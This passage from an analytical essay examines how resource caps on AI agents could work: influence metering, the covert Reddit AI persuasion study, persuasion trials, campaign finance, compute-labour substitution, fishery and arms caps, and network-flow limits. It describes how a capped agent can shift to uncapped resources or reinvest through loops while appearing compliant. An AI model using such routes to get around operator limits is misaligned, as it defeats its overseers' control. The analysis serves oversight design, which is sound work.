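| **Quantifiability** | High for one kind of machine or one kind of harm; low for a mixed fleet | Medium, because totals rely on sales figures and assumed retirements | Medium for paid hours; low for what people can do in them |
| **Detectability** | High for its own machines; medium for rented ones; low for hacked ones | High for a large factory; low for small drones and borrowed machines | Medium on hiring platforms; low elsewhere |
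| **Excludability** | High for machines it can switch off; low for others | Medium, through makers, suppliers and remote services | Low, because anyone the agent can contact might agree |
| **Supply concentration** | High if all the machines share one controller | Medium for magnets and gears; low for finished robots | Low |

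## Influence

Influence is the capacity to change what other people or institutions do. An agent might gain it by persuading a customer, threatening a supplier or earning an official's trust. A favour won by persuasion can matter more to the agent than anything it could have bought. Money buys some influence, and agents can exert much of it over a network connection, but a short letter from a friend can persuade someone whom an expensive campaign did not.

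### Why influence doesn't add up

Suppose an agent wants to change the decision of a seven-member planning committee that votes by majority, and all seven members start out opposed. Persuading three of them doesn't change the decision, but persuading a fourth reverses it. An inspector who counted persuaded members would record a steady rise from zero to four, even though the agent had no effect on the decision until the fourth member was persuaded.

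Influence is also hard to add up across people. An agent that moves 100 people by one point on a 100-point scale of opinion has the same total influence as one that moves one person by 100 points, but the first agent may not have changed anybody's vote. People also differ in what they can do once persuaded, and some persuade others in turn, so the total depends on where the inspector stops counting. If a minister resigns after a newspaper and an agent both urged it, and either would have been enough, crediting each with the resignation counts it twice.

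A better unit wouldn't make the accounting identity work for influence, because influence isn't conserved. A chip that enters a warehouse has to come from somewhere, but an agent can gain a person's trust without taking it from anyone, and can lose it in an afternoon if the person discovers a lie. An inspector has no opening stock to count and no deliveries to record, so can't calculate an unaccounted quantity. Influence is sometimes rival, since two lobbyists who want opposite votes from the same official can't both succeed, but that doesn't provide a unit to measure it in.

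Researchers have defined an agent's general power precisely enough to calculate it in small models. Turner and colleagues, in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), base their definition on the average value an agent could attain from a given position, taken over many possible goals. Suppose one room has three exits and another has one, and each goal gives every exit a random value between 0 and 1. The best exit is worth 0.75 on average in the first room and 0.5 in the second. A related measure, empowerment, is the amount of information an agent's actions can send to its own later observations. An agent that can reliably bring about any of eight distinguishable outcomes has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of empowerment. No instrument measures either quantity directly. Both have to be calculated from a model of what the agent can do and what would follow, and nobody has such a model for a city or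 a parliament. The first measure also depends on which goals are averaged, much as Tarsney's result would suggest.

### The Reddit experiment

On the Reddit forum r/changemyview, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Anyone whose view changes can award the commenter a point called a delta, so deltas are roughly a public score of persuasion. The forum had more than 3.8 million members when University of Zurich researchers secretly tested AI on it, according to The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent*.

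The test ran from November 2024 to March 2025. Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users* reports that the bots posted more than 1,700 comments under invented identities, including a male rape victim and a black man opposed to the Black Lives Matter movement. Another bot searched users' profiles so the replies could appeal to each person. Willison (2025), in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, notes that researchers reviewed the comments before posting them.

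The moderators learned of the experiment only because the researchers told them, and on 26 April 2025 the moderators informed the forum. Reddit said it had not known either, though its filters may have flagged some of the accounts. The volume of comments would not have exposed the researchers, since 1,700 comments over four months is about 14 a day. Willison mentions dozens of accounts, while heise online's *Unwanted AI experiment on Reddit* gives the number as 13. Even with only 13 accounts, each would have averaged about one comment a day.

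Unlike the farmer's hidden borehole, these comments were all public, but readers couldn't tell that software had written them or that one team was behind all the accounts. No one could see how many silent readers had changed their minds, either. PC Gamer's *Outraged Redditors discover they have been subject to a secret chatbot experiment* reports that AI posts were three to six times more persuasive than humans. That figure warrants caution because the university has said the results will not be published.

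The forum's members had not agreed to take part. Some discussed sexual violence with what they took to be a survivor, while software searched their posting history for ways to persuade them. Reddit's top lawyer, Ben Lee, called the study an "improper and highly unethical experiment", and 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the company considered legal action. The university stood by its approval of the study but indicated that the principal investigator had received a warning, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025).

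These objections would also apply to a regulator. To measure covert influence on the public, officials would have to find out what people believed before and after someone tried to persuade them, which would be far more intrusive than a census of chips.

### What a persuasion trial measures

Researchers can measure persuasion openly if people volunteer. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in Britain with 6,923 consenting participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with an AI or a human persuader without being told which, typically for about 14 minutes, and then rated the policy again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

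The AI systems moved opinion about 13 points further than the control conversations did. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved it 8.3 points, and professional canvassers moved it 6.9. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average donation by about 7 pence, while Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21 pence.

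These are careful measurements, but an operator could not use the method to meter influence continuously, because it compares groups. Of the participants who began by opposing a policy, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human. Nobody can tell whether a particular convert would also have changed their mind after a different conversation. The groups also have to be large. With roughly 1,000 conversations for each type of human persuader, the margin of error on the AI's lead was still about 1.5 points. An agent that negotiates with 50 suppliers will never produce that much data, and its operator has no control group.

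The result also depends on the topic and on when it is measured. The AI's lead over human persuaders ranged from 3.0 points on one policy to 9.6 on another. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again, typically ten months later for the first two experiments and five for the third, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Four and a half months after the donation experiment, the researchers detected no effect on a new donation. An operator who recorded an effect of 13 points would not know when to start reducing that figure.

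Some effects of an opinion last after the opinion has changed. For example, a person who signs a contract an hour after the conversation is still bound by it even if their enthusiasm later fades. The participants were also paid volunteers talking to strangers, so the figures may not apply to a colleague who has worked with an agent for months.

### Channels, content and free speech

An operator can refuse an agent an email account, and a platform can close the agent accounts it finds. Hackenburg and colleagues expect identity checks on platforms to keep some persuasive AI from reaching its intended audience. But closing a channel to prevent persuasion also blocks its other uses, so an AI travel agent that can't write to a hotel can't book a room there.

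It is much harder to let an agent speak while preventing it from persuading. A doctor who tells a patient that smoking causes cancer informs and persuades in the same sentence. In the three opinion experiments, the AI systems were instructed to supply information, which earlier research had found to be the most effective strategy for persuasion. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted most of the difference in persuasiveness between kinds of persuader. To prevent persuasion in these experiments, a rule would have had to ban supplying information too.

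Somebody would therefore have to judge the content for more than its truth. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes of opinion. Participants' sense that a partner had lied was also almost unrelated to the share of false claims the partner had made. A ban on false statements might make an agent more honest without making it much less persuasive.

Labelling messages as AI-generated is a milder measure. It would have spared the Reddit users one of the deceptions, and it lets people stop reading. But Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which such labels did not make the messages less persuasive to those who kept reading.

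Limits on what an agent may say also restrict the people who use it and those who want to hear from it. A cap on how many people an agent may contact might stop a fraud, but it would also stop a tenants' group from recruiting members, which involves freedom of association as well as speech. Cheap, skilled persuasion could help small charities compete with richer organisations. Officials who decide which persuasion to allow may also start by restricting their critics. Issacharoff and Karlan (1999), in *The Hydraulics of Campaign Finance Reform*, recall that enforcement of modern US campaign finance law began with an attempt to suppress a small group of activists who had called for President Nixon's impeachment.

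AI companies already have some of this power without any new law. If a few of them supply the most persuasive models, they can decide which positions those models can be used to argue for. That makes these companies an obvious place for a regulator to intervene, and it is also a good reason to worry about who controls them.

### Capping the money instead

More than half of the world's democracies limit what candidates spend and avoid judging what they say. Spending can be totalled in pounds or dollars, and campaigns can document it with receipts.

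A U.S. law passed in 1971 and amended in 1974 limited individuals to giving a candidate for federal office $1,000 per election, and to spending $1,000 independently to support or oppose one. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the limit on contributions but struck down the limit on independent spending.

The Court reasoned that a donor may expect a favour in return for a large contribution, so a limit helps prevent corruption and the appearance of it. People who pay for their own advertisements give nothing to the candidate, and a limit on that spending reduces how much they can say. The government had also argued that limits would give rich and poor candidates more equal opportunities. The encyclopaedia entry *Buckley v. Valeo 424 U.S. 1 (1976)* explains that the Court did not accept this as a reason to restrict the speech of the rich. The Court did uphold the rules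 on disclosure and record-keeping, according to *Buckley v. Valeo*, a summary by the FEC, which enforces the law. The system for measuring campaign money therefore largely survived, but the limits now applied only to contributions and not to spending.

A supporter with $10,000 could therefore give the candidate $1,000 and spend the other $9,000 on advertisements, as long as the supporter and the candidate did not coordinate. In *Citizens United* (2010), the Court gave companies and trade unions the same freedom to spend independently.

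Issacharoff and Karlan, law professors, argue that political money behaves like water: when one channel closes, it flows into others. If the law restricts gifts to candidates, donors give to parties. If it restricts gifts to parties too, they give to committees and independent groups. If it also restricted those, rich people could still buy newspapers. In Wisconsin, independent spending rose sharply after contribution limits took effect in 1994. In 1998 Russell Feingold, a Wisconsin senator and leading advocate of reform, accepted tight limits on his own campaign. When he began to fall in the polls, the national Democratic Party and the Sierra Club, an environmental group, ran advertisements for him, and he kept his seat.

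Their main worry is that a cap could divert money from candidates, who have to take positions on many issues and face the voters, to single-issue groups, which do neither. The total amount of political money could stay the same while the people spending it became less accountable.

The argument relies more on examples than on measurements of how much money moves. Issacharoff and Karlan themselves give a reason to think some of it does not move. Many donors want a politician's gratitude, and independent advertisements may annoy the candidate they support as well as the opponent.

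### What spending limits achieved

A cap can also have some effect when every pound finds another route. Fouirnaies (2018), in *How Do Campaign Spending Limits Affect Electoral Competition?*, describes a model in which candidates divide their money between formal spending, which the law caps, and informal spending, which it doesn't:

campaign input = a × formal spending + b × informal spending

In the model, formal spending is more effective than informal spending, so a is larger than b. Suppose a = 1, b = 0.6, and a candidate has £15,000 but may spend only £10,000 of it formally. If the other £5,000 goes on informal methods, the total input is 10,000 + 0.6 × 5,000 = 13,000, compared with 15,000 without the cap. The candidate still spends all the money, but it has 13 per cent less effect.

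When Brazil capped spending in elections for mayor, the rules produced a sudden jump in the caps. In *Money and Politics*, Avis, Ferraz and colleagues (2022) used this jump to separate the effect of a stricter cap from other differences between places. Stricter caps attracted more candidates, who were less wealthy and relied less on their own money, and fewer mayors won re-election. But the new competition did not significantly improve education or health in the short run.

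Britain has much longer records. An Act of 1883 capped candidates' spending and made them file accounts with receipts within 28 days of an election. Those who failed to file, or filed false returns, risked fines, a ban from office or prison. About 99.7 per cent of candidates filed in time, although the returns cover only what candidates declared.

Fouirnaies used these records to study more than 70,000 candidates between 1885 and 2019. The formula for the limits changed several times, and some changes affected only certain constituencies, so he could compare those with the rest. In *How Do Campaign Spending Limits Affect Elections?* (2020), he finds that higher limits make campaigns more expensive, reduce the number of candidates and give sitting members a larger advantage. In an earlier draft, with data ending in 2010, he finds that raising the limit by £100,000 in 2018 prices increased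 the average campaign's cost by £43,000 and reduced the number of candidates by 0.3. The average limit was only about £38,000, so a more typical rise of £10,000 would add around £4,300.

CEPR, a network of economists, reports that all the candidates in a British general election together once spent the equivalent of up to 20,000 average adult incomes, and now spend about 500. Legal spending limits contributed to this fall, but they no longer restrain most candidates, who now spend about a third of what the law allows, compared with three-quarters between 1885 and 1911. The correlation between a candidate's spending and votes has grown stronger, so a pound may not represent the same amount of influence as it did in 1885.

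Caps on campaign money therefore made elections more open to challengers in both countries, but neither study shows that the caps reduced the total influence of wealthy people. Fouirnaies points out that nobody can observe a campaign's total input, because part of it is informal, so he had to test the theory on declared spending.

### What an operator can count

An operator setting limits for its own agent has a simpler task than a government because it decides what the agent may do on its behalf. It can start with a spending cap, but AI makes persuasion cheaper, so the same cap allows many more conversations. The canvassers in the donation experiment earned £140 an hour, so a ten-minute conversation cost about £23 and £1,000 would pay for 43. If an AI system's side of a conversation costs 5 pence in computation, £1,000 pays for 20,000.

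The agent still has to find people who will listen. Participants received about £12 an hour, or £2 for ten minutes. An agent that had to pay people to listen at that rate could afford only about 490 conversations, so the spending cap would limit it mainly because listeners cost money. The cap would not limit an agent whose users come to it for free.

Operators can also limit the length and speed of messages. The AI systems normally wrote 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, whereas elite debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues gave one group of AI conversations a target of 51 words and a delay of 92 seconds, the AI lost its entire lead over debaters who had spent about eight hours with a tool for practising against it. Limiting these two easily counted quantities narrowed the gap more than any of the attempts to improve the humans'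 performance.

Even so, the restricted AI still moved opinion by nearly 10 points. Its side of a typical conversation shrank from about 1,900 words to 350, a cut of more than 80 per cent, and the number of checkable claims fell from 37 to 12, but its effect fell by only about 30 per cent. An operator who halves an agent's word allowance should not expect to halve its influence. The models followed length instructions only loosely, so the researchers had to adjust the target daily to get the right average. A strict cap would have to be built into the software that sends the messages.

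Shorter messages don't limit the size of the audience. For mass persuasion, the number of people reached may matter more than how persuasive each conversation is, because reach varies far more. A cap of 100 new contacts a week would rule out a national campaign, but one of those contacts could still be a minister, so an operator can also restrict who the agent may write to, as with network destinations. Counting addresses is not enough to count people, since one person may have three addresses and one address may belong to a mailing list with 5,000 subscribers. Nobody yet knows whether the persuasive effect of repeated conversations with the same person accumulates, so it would be sensible to count those separately.

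A cap on accounts addresses impersonation. In the Reddit experiment, a limit on messages per account would have caught nothing if each account posted about once a day. A limit of one account with a truthful profile would have prevented the invented survivors and counsellors. Operators can enforce this account limit for accounts they issue, provided the agent can't open others. A platform can't tell that 13 accounts belong to one team unless it verifies who is behind them, and verification would remove the anonymity that real survivors may need to speak.

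Like force limits on robots, limits on these counts are useful because each restricts one way of doing harm. But an agent can comply with all of them and still do harm by persuading the one person whose decision matters.

### Rating influence

The last column rates campaign spending, the substitute with the longest record.

| Property | Influence: operator | Influence: outside authority | Campaign spending: outside authority |
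|---|---|---|---|
| **Quantifiability** | Low, though messages, contacts and accounts are easy to count | Low | High for declared spending; low for the influence it buys |
| **Detectability** | Medium, because logs show what an agent wrote but not whom it persuaded | Low for covert accounts; medium for open campaigns | High for candidates who must file receipts; low for groups that need not disclose |
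| **Excludability** | Medium, because it can close channels but any open one allows persuasion | Low where the law protects speech; medium through platforms | Medium, depending on what the constitution allows |
| **Supply concentration** | High if every message passes through one gateway | Medium, because a few platforms and model suppliers reach many people but anyone can talk | Low, because money can come from many donors and groups |

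## What a cap on metered resources does when others are uncapped

An agent that has used up its message allowance can still make its next campaign more persuasive, and a company that has reached a limit on chips can still hire more researchers. Both make up for a capped resource with an uncapped one, as American political donors did when the law limited contributions but not independent advertisements. The cap's effect then depends on how well the uncapped resource can replace the capped one.

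### The elasticity of substitution

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. Suppose ovens become 10 per cent more expensive relative to bakers' wages, and a bakery changes its mix of the two to keep its costs down. The elasticity is 0.5 if the bakery ends up with about 5 per cent fewer ovens per baker, and 2 if it ends up with about 20 per cent fewer. An elasticity of zero means that the inputs only work in fixed proportions, as when a bicycle factory that has run out of frames gains nothing from more wheels.

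A standard formula, the production function with constant elasticity of substitution, turns this number into a forecast of what a cap does. With one metered input M, one unmetered input U and equal weights on both,

output = (½ × M^ρ + ½ × U^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

and σ is the elasticity. At an elasticity of exactly 1, ρ is zero and the formula becomes √(M × U).

Suppose an authority caps the metered resource, M, at 100 while the uncapped resource, U, grows to 10,000. At an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, ρ is −1 and output is 2 × 100 × 10,000 ÷ 10,100, or about 198. At an elasticity of 2, ρ is ½ and output is (½ × 10 + ½ × 100)², or 3,025.

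| Elasticity | Output when U = 100 | U = 10,000 | U = 1 million | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0.5** | 100 | 198 | 200 | 200 |
| **0.8** | 100 | 533 | 1,093 | 1,600 |
| **1** | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | None |
| **2** | 100 | 3,025 | 255,025 | None |

Output has a ceiling only if the elasticity is below 1. With equal weights, the ceiling is 2^(σ/(1 − σ)) times the cap and rises steeply as the elasticity σ approaches 1. It is twice the cap at 0.5, 16 times at 0.8 and 512 times at 0.9. So an authority that knows only that the elasticity is below 1 could have a ceiling far too high to be useful.

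A cap can reduce output even when it doesn't limit how high output can go. The next table shows how output changes if the authority halves M to 50 while U stays at 10,000, and how much U an agent would need to restore its earlier output.

| Elasticity | Output after halving M | Change | U needed to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.5** | 99.5 | −50% | No amount is enough |
| **1** | 707 | −29% | 20,000 |
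| **2** | 2,866 | −5% | About 10,600 |

At an elasticity of 2, even a complete ban on M would leave output at 2,500. At 1 or below, output without M is zero, so economists call M an essential input. Capping an essential input doesn't always cap output, though. At an elasticity of exactly 1, enough U will make up for any shortage of M, as long as some M is available.

The formula assumes that the elasticity stays the same however lopsided the mix becomes. But people often find better substitutes given a few years to look, so a cap may restrict an agent more at first than later.

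### Compute and research labour

AI companies do research by combining researchers' work with compute for experiments. If AI systems take over the researchers' work, a company could have far more labour without hiring anyone. A regulator who caps compute needs to know whether AI systems that improve AI could then keep speeding up progress on a fixed stock of chips, the question Whitfill and Wu (2025) asked in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*

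They collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, computation became much cheaper relative to wages. The elasticity is the slope in

ln(research compute per employee) = constant + σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute)

so it shows how strongly the companies shifted towards compute as its relative price fell. The estimate was 2.58, which would make compute and labour good substitutes and leave a cap on compute with no ceiling.

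Whitfill and Wu then changed the definition of the compute input. A researcher who wants to know whether an idea works in the largest models needs experiments of nearly that size, so the experiments grow along with the models. They therefore used the number of such experiments a company could run, calculated as its research compute divided by the compute it used for training. With this input, the estimated elasticity was −0.10. This elasticity can't be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

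An invented example shows how the same history can support both answers. Suppose that wages double, the price of an operation falls to a tenth, a leading model comes to need 100 times as many operations, and the company starts spending a larger share of its budget on compute. Relative to wages, an operation is now 20 times cheaper, but a full-scale experiment is five times as expensive. If operations are the true input, the company's spending shifted toward something that became cheaper, as happens with good substitutes. If the true input is full-scale experiments, the company is spending a larger share on something that became more expensive, as buyers do when they can't replace it.

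The data can't show which input is the right one. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of full-scale experiments, and they warn that it could make the second estimate "badly wrong". Once the regression also controls for training compute, only headcount is left for it to explain.

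The first estimate is also less certain than it looks. It stayed above 1 in most of their checks, including one limited to DeepMind, for which they had the best wage data. But when they calculated compute prices differently, it fell to 0.89 (standard error 0.10), which is too close to 1 to tell whether the true elasticity is above or below 1. With equal weights, an elasticity of 0.89 would put the ceiling at roughly 300 times the cap.

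The two results lead to different forecasts. If the elasticity is above 1, progress on fixed chips could accelerate by itself, as long as new ideas don't become harder to find too quickly. If it is below 1, progress could accelerate only if each proportional improvement in algorithms made the next one easier, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* concludes that there is a good chance compute would not slow a software intelligence explosion until its late stages. Sceptics argue that machine learning is empirical, so progress eventually depends on running experiments, however many AI researchers are available to design them. The paper replies that labour probably replaces compute more easily in AI research than economists' estimates from other fields would suggest. Better-chosen experiments and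 tests on small models could plausibly save compute, but they help less if results from small models don't carry over to large ones. Whitfill and Wu's second definition is meant to capture this problem.

The division between a capped and an uncapped input is also less clean than the formula suggests, because AI researchers run on chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists human labour, experimental compute, inference compute and training compute as possible bottlenecks. A cap on all of a company's chips would cover the last three. In Whitfill and Wu's model, the number of AI researchers a company can run is

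copies = algorithm quality × inference compute ÷ compute needed per copy

If its number of chips is fixed, the company can run more copies of its AI only by improving its algorithms or by taking chips away from experiments and training. A cap on total chips therefore also restricts AI labour, while a cap on experiments alone would not.

An input that is essential now may not remain so. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) assumes an elasticity of substitution below 1 between the tasks that make up research, so the tasks only people can do hold back all the others. But in its model, each 1 per cent improvement in technology shrinks the share of those tasks by a fixed percentage. A limit on human researchers would therefore constrain research less as AI systems learned to do their work. The model doesn't cover shortages of compute for experiments or training, so it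 can't show whether a cap on chips would weaken in the same way.

For now, a regulator could expect a cap on research compute to slow research, but would be unwise to count on a ceiling.

### Limits on fishing boats

Fisheries provide evidence from caps that governments have imposed. Canada has limited the number of boats in British Columbia's commercial salmon fishery since 1969 and the tonnage of each boat since 1971. It did not limit crew, fuel, or gear such as nets and lines.

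Dupont (1990), in *Input Controls in a Fishery*, used a 1982 survey to test whether skippers had replaced tonnage with these other inputs. Ordinary elasticities assume that a business can choose every input freely, but a skipper at the tonnage limit can't. Dupont therefore estimated how the use of each unrestricted input changes when the restricted input changes by 1 per cent. The figures below restate her results as the effect of tightening the tonnage limit by 10 per cent. Seine boats surround a shoal with a large net, and gillnet-troll boats use both hanging nets and towed lines.

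| Input | Seine boats | Gillnet-troll boats |
|---|---|---|
| **Crew** | No clear change | 4.5% less |
| **Fuel** | 3.4% less | 5.7% less |
| **Gear** | 4.3% more | No clear change |

Under a limit on tonnage, seine skippers made up for smaller boats by using more gear. On gillnet-troll boats, the limit also reduced the use of crew and fuel. Boats that only trolled responded like the seiners, and boats that only used gillnets responded like the gillnet-troll boats. The seine figures come from only 21 boats, and the gear figure is only weakly significant.

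Dupont judges the cap by whether it stopped skippers from spending their profits on a race for the same fish. It did so for two of the four types of boat, but those two landed only 38 per cent of the catch. Seiners, for which it failed, landed another 38 per cent with 8 per cent of the boats. An average over all boats would have made the cap look more successful than it was, because the skippers who could most easily substitute uncapped resources for capped ones also caught the most fish per boat.

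The government still considered the fleet too large. Starting in 1996, Canada spent C$80 million buying and retiring salmon licences, and it began another round of purchases in 1998 (Muse 1999, *Fleet Reduction in British Columbia's Commercial Salmon Fisheries*). If input limits had fully controlled fishing capacity, there would have been less to buy back, although poor fish runs or low prices could also leave a fleet too large.

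Fishing crews tend to respond similarly to limits on time at sea. FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, describes fisheries where managers cap the season's total catch but not the fleet's capacity, so crews have to compete for shares and those who don't keep up see theirs shrink. In British Columbia's halibut fishery, the season fell from 65 days in 1980 to six in 1990 as crews landed the permitted catch faster and faster. A cap on fishing days would have had to keep tightening to have any effect on such a fleet.

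The cap on total catch could still protect the fish, since officials could weigh what the boats landed and close the season, but it did not prevent wasted effort. Dupont recommends giving each boat its own tradable quota of fish, or taxing the catch, instead of limiting what skippers use to catch it. Both remedies rely on weighing salmon at the dock, but many of the outcomes that a cap on an agent's resources is meant to prevent cannot be measured in a similar way.

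### Missile launchers and warheads

In May 1972, after the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), the United States and the Soviet Union signed an Interim Agreement that capped launchers for long-range nuclear missiles. According to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*, the agreement limited the United States to 1,054 land-based silos and 710 submarine launch tubes, and the Soviet Union to 1,618 silos and 950 tubes. It set no limit on bombers or the number of warheads each missile carried.

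Launchers were sensible to cap because each side could count the other's without visiting, mostly by satellite. Satellites could not show how many warheads a missile carried, and both countries were learning to fit several warheads to one missile and aim each at a separate target. The year-end estimates below are from *US-USSR Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces 1946-1987* by Norris, Arkin and Cochran, who describe their Soviet figures as more tentative than their US ones.

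| | Missile launchers | Missile warheads | Warheads per launcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| **United States, 1972** | 1,710 | 4,028 | 2.4 |
| **United States, 1977** | 1,710 | 6,976 | 4.1 |
| **Soviet Union, 1972** | 2,050 | 2,005 | 1.0 |
| **Soviet Union, 1977** | 2,405 | 3,674 | 1.5 |
| **Soviet Union, 1980** | 2,388 | 6,912 | 2.9 |

During the agreement's five-year term, the United States added no launchers but increased its warheads by 73 per cent. The Soviet Union had fewer land-based launchers in 1980 than in 1972, but more than three times as many warheads on them. Soviet archival records cited in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008) confirm the trend, showing almost 500 multiple-warhead land-based missiles carrying more than 3,000 warheads by 1978–79.

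The cap did not cause this growth. The United States had kept its number of missiles constant since 1967 and had begun fitting multiple warheads in 1970, two years before it signed the agreement. But the agreement left the growth unrestricted, which the encyclopaedia entry *SALT Treaties* describes as "seriously undercutting" the value of the limits on launchers.

The total number of warheads is a product:

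warheads = launchers × warheads per launcher

A cap on launchers alone therefore works like a cap at an elasticity of 1. It lowers the total number of warheads in proportion but sets no maximum unless something else limits the number per launcher. Here, missile size set that limit. No Soviet land-based missile carried more than ten warheads, and ten on each of the 1,398 launchers in service in 1980 would have made 13,980. Podvig cites American projections of up to 14,000 by the mid-1980s, while Norris and colleagues put the actual number in 1986 at 6,420. The agreement also helped to limit warheads per launcher by banning significant increases in silo dimensions, which made it harder to replace small missiles with large ones.

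The cap did more than the warhead totals suggest. FAS's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* records that the Soviet Union had been deploying about 200 land-based missiles a year. Five more years at that pace would have added 1,000 launchers, enough to carry about 3,600 warheads at the average loading of 1980, though the Soviet Union might have slowed down anyway. Each side had to dismantle older launchers to add submarine tubes above an agreed level. Both also promised not to interfere with the other's means of verification or hide weapons from them, which made later limits easier to check.

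Negotiators then tried to cap the substitute. *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)* describes a framework that limited each side to 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers, of which no more than 1,320 could carry multiple warheads. The two sides signed a treaty in June 1979, but the US Senate never ratified it.

Missile accuracy was another input that overhead surveillance could not measure. Podvig finds that American intelligence knew the number of Soviet missiles well but overestimated their accuracy. It thought the improved versions of the late 1970s would land half their warheads within 220 to 280 metres of a target, while Soviet planners, working from test flights, put the distance at 350 to 400 metres. The error made American silos look far more vulnerable than they were and helped to justify a large American build-up. When a cap fixes the metered quantity, rivals still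 have to guess about the rest, and in this case a wrong guess added to the competition that the cap was meant to slow.

### Effort moves to what nobody measures

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom gave a general explanation for such shifts in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). The paper considers how to pay workers who divide their attention between several tasks when the employer can measure only some of them. One of its examples is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. A teacher paid this way has a reason to drill pupils for the test and neglect their curiosity, which tests don't measure.

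If two tasks compete for the same hours and tire the worker equally, the worker will do both only if an extra hour on each brings the same reward. When the employer can't measure one task, an extra hour on it earns nothing, so the worker will put all their effort into the other task if it carries any bonus. Holmström and Milgrom conclude that an employer who needs both tasks done may do best to pay a flat wage, even though one task is easy to measure.

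Like a bonus, a cap redirects effort, but away from what is counted rather than toward it. Once an agent has spent its advertising budget, it gains nothing by planning another advertisement. If its instructions are to raise sales as far as possible, it will put that planning into something uncounted, such as winning over journalists. Asking for less would be the equivalent of a flat wage. An agent told to sell 200 tickets, rather than as many as it can, has no reason to look for substitutes for advertising once it has sold them.

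Employers can also forbid some activities. Holmström and Milgrom argue that this makes more sense the harder it is to reward good performance on the main job. The same reasoning applies to lists of permitted network destinations, which rule out uncounted activities without anyone having to measure them.

The comparison is limited because Holmström and Milgrom assume that workers find effort burdensome and respond consistently to incentives. An AI agent may do neither, so we shouldn't expect it to shift its effort as predictably as their model implies. Their result is more useful for deciding where to look for problems than for predicting what an agent will do.

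### Resources as a network of exchanges

So far we have assumed that each resource contributes directly to the outcome. An agent can also convert one resource into another, for example by paying for compute or hiring people to persuade others. These exchanges form a network, and a theorem about networks shows which sets of limits are enough.

A network of pipes carries water from a reservoir to a city, and each pipe has a maximum flow. A "cut" is any set of pipes whose removal would separate the reservoir from the city. All the water has to pass through every cut, so the flow can't exceed the combined capacity of the pipes in the smallest one. The max-flow min-cut theorem is that the maximum flow equals this capacity. Likewise, an agent under a resource cap can reach the limit set by the smallest cut if it plans well, so the authority shouldn't count on a lower limit.

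The following network is an invented example. In it, all resources share a unit, thousands of dollars' worth a month, although influence has no such unit in reality.

| Exchange | Most it can carry |
|---|---|
| **Agent puts money to work** | 100 |
| **Agent persuades people without paying** | 30 |
| **Money buys compute** | 60 |
| **Money hires labour** | 40 |
| **Compute acts on the outcome** | 50 |
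| **Labour acts on the outcome** | 30 |
| **Labour produces influence** | 20 |
| **Influence acts on the outcome** | 80 |

Without any caps, 120 units can reach the outcome. Compute delivers 50, hired workers deliver 30 directly and 10 by persuading others, and the agent's own persuasion delivers 30. The smallest cut consists of free persuasion (30), hiring (40) and the use of compute on the outcome (50), which also total 120.

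| Limit imposed | Most that can reach the outcome |
|---|---|
| **None** | 120 |
| **Workers may not act on the outcome directly** | 100 |
| **Purchases of compute limited to 10** | 80 |
| **Money limited to 20** | 50 |
| **Money limited to zero** | 30 |
| **Money limited to 20 and free persuasion to 5** | 25 |

Barring workers from acting directly closes a link that carried 30, but the total falls by only 20 because the workers spend more time persuading people. The limit on money lowers the total more, since it covers both compute and hired labour, but an agent with no money can still achieve 30 through persuasion. Only the limits in the last row cover every route out of the agent, and the two numbers add up to the new maximum.

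The theorem assumes that exchanging one resource for another never produces a gain, but real exchanges sometimes do. Suppose spending is capped at $20, but a dollar of compute does work that would otherwise cost $5. The cap then allows up to $100 worth of work, and more each year as compute prices fall. An authority that sets caps early in a chain of exchanges has to account for every later gain.

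A loop causes more trouble. Suppose the hired workers raise donations, each dollar of their pay brings in $1.20, and nobody limits hiring or donations. The agent starts with its permitted 20 and reinvests everything. After nine rounds it has

20 × 1.2^9 ≈ 103

which is more than it could use before the cap. The operator still provides only 20, so its own meter shows full compliance. As with the shop's cap on net spending, the remedy is to cap a gross amount, here at any link in the loop. If hiring can't exceed 10 a month, donations can't exceed 12.

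The illustration makes the authority's task harder in one respect, because contributions from different routes add up as if compute, labour and influence were perfect substitutes. When an outcome needs several resources together, the agent may achieve much less than the smallest cut would allow. For example, a campaign with unlimited leaflets but nobody to deliver them wins few votes. The authority can therefore set a maximum on what the agent achieves either by limiting every route or by limiting one resource that all the successful plans require.

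### Limits per agent and limits in total

All these calculations treat the agent as one party with one allowance. Software can be copied, and a limit that applies to each copy says little about what they can do together:

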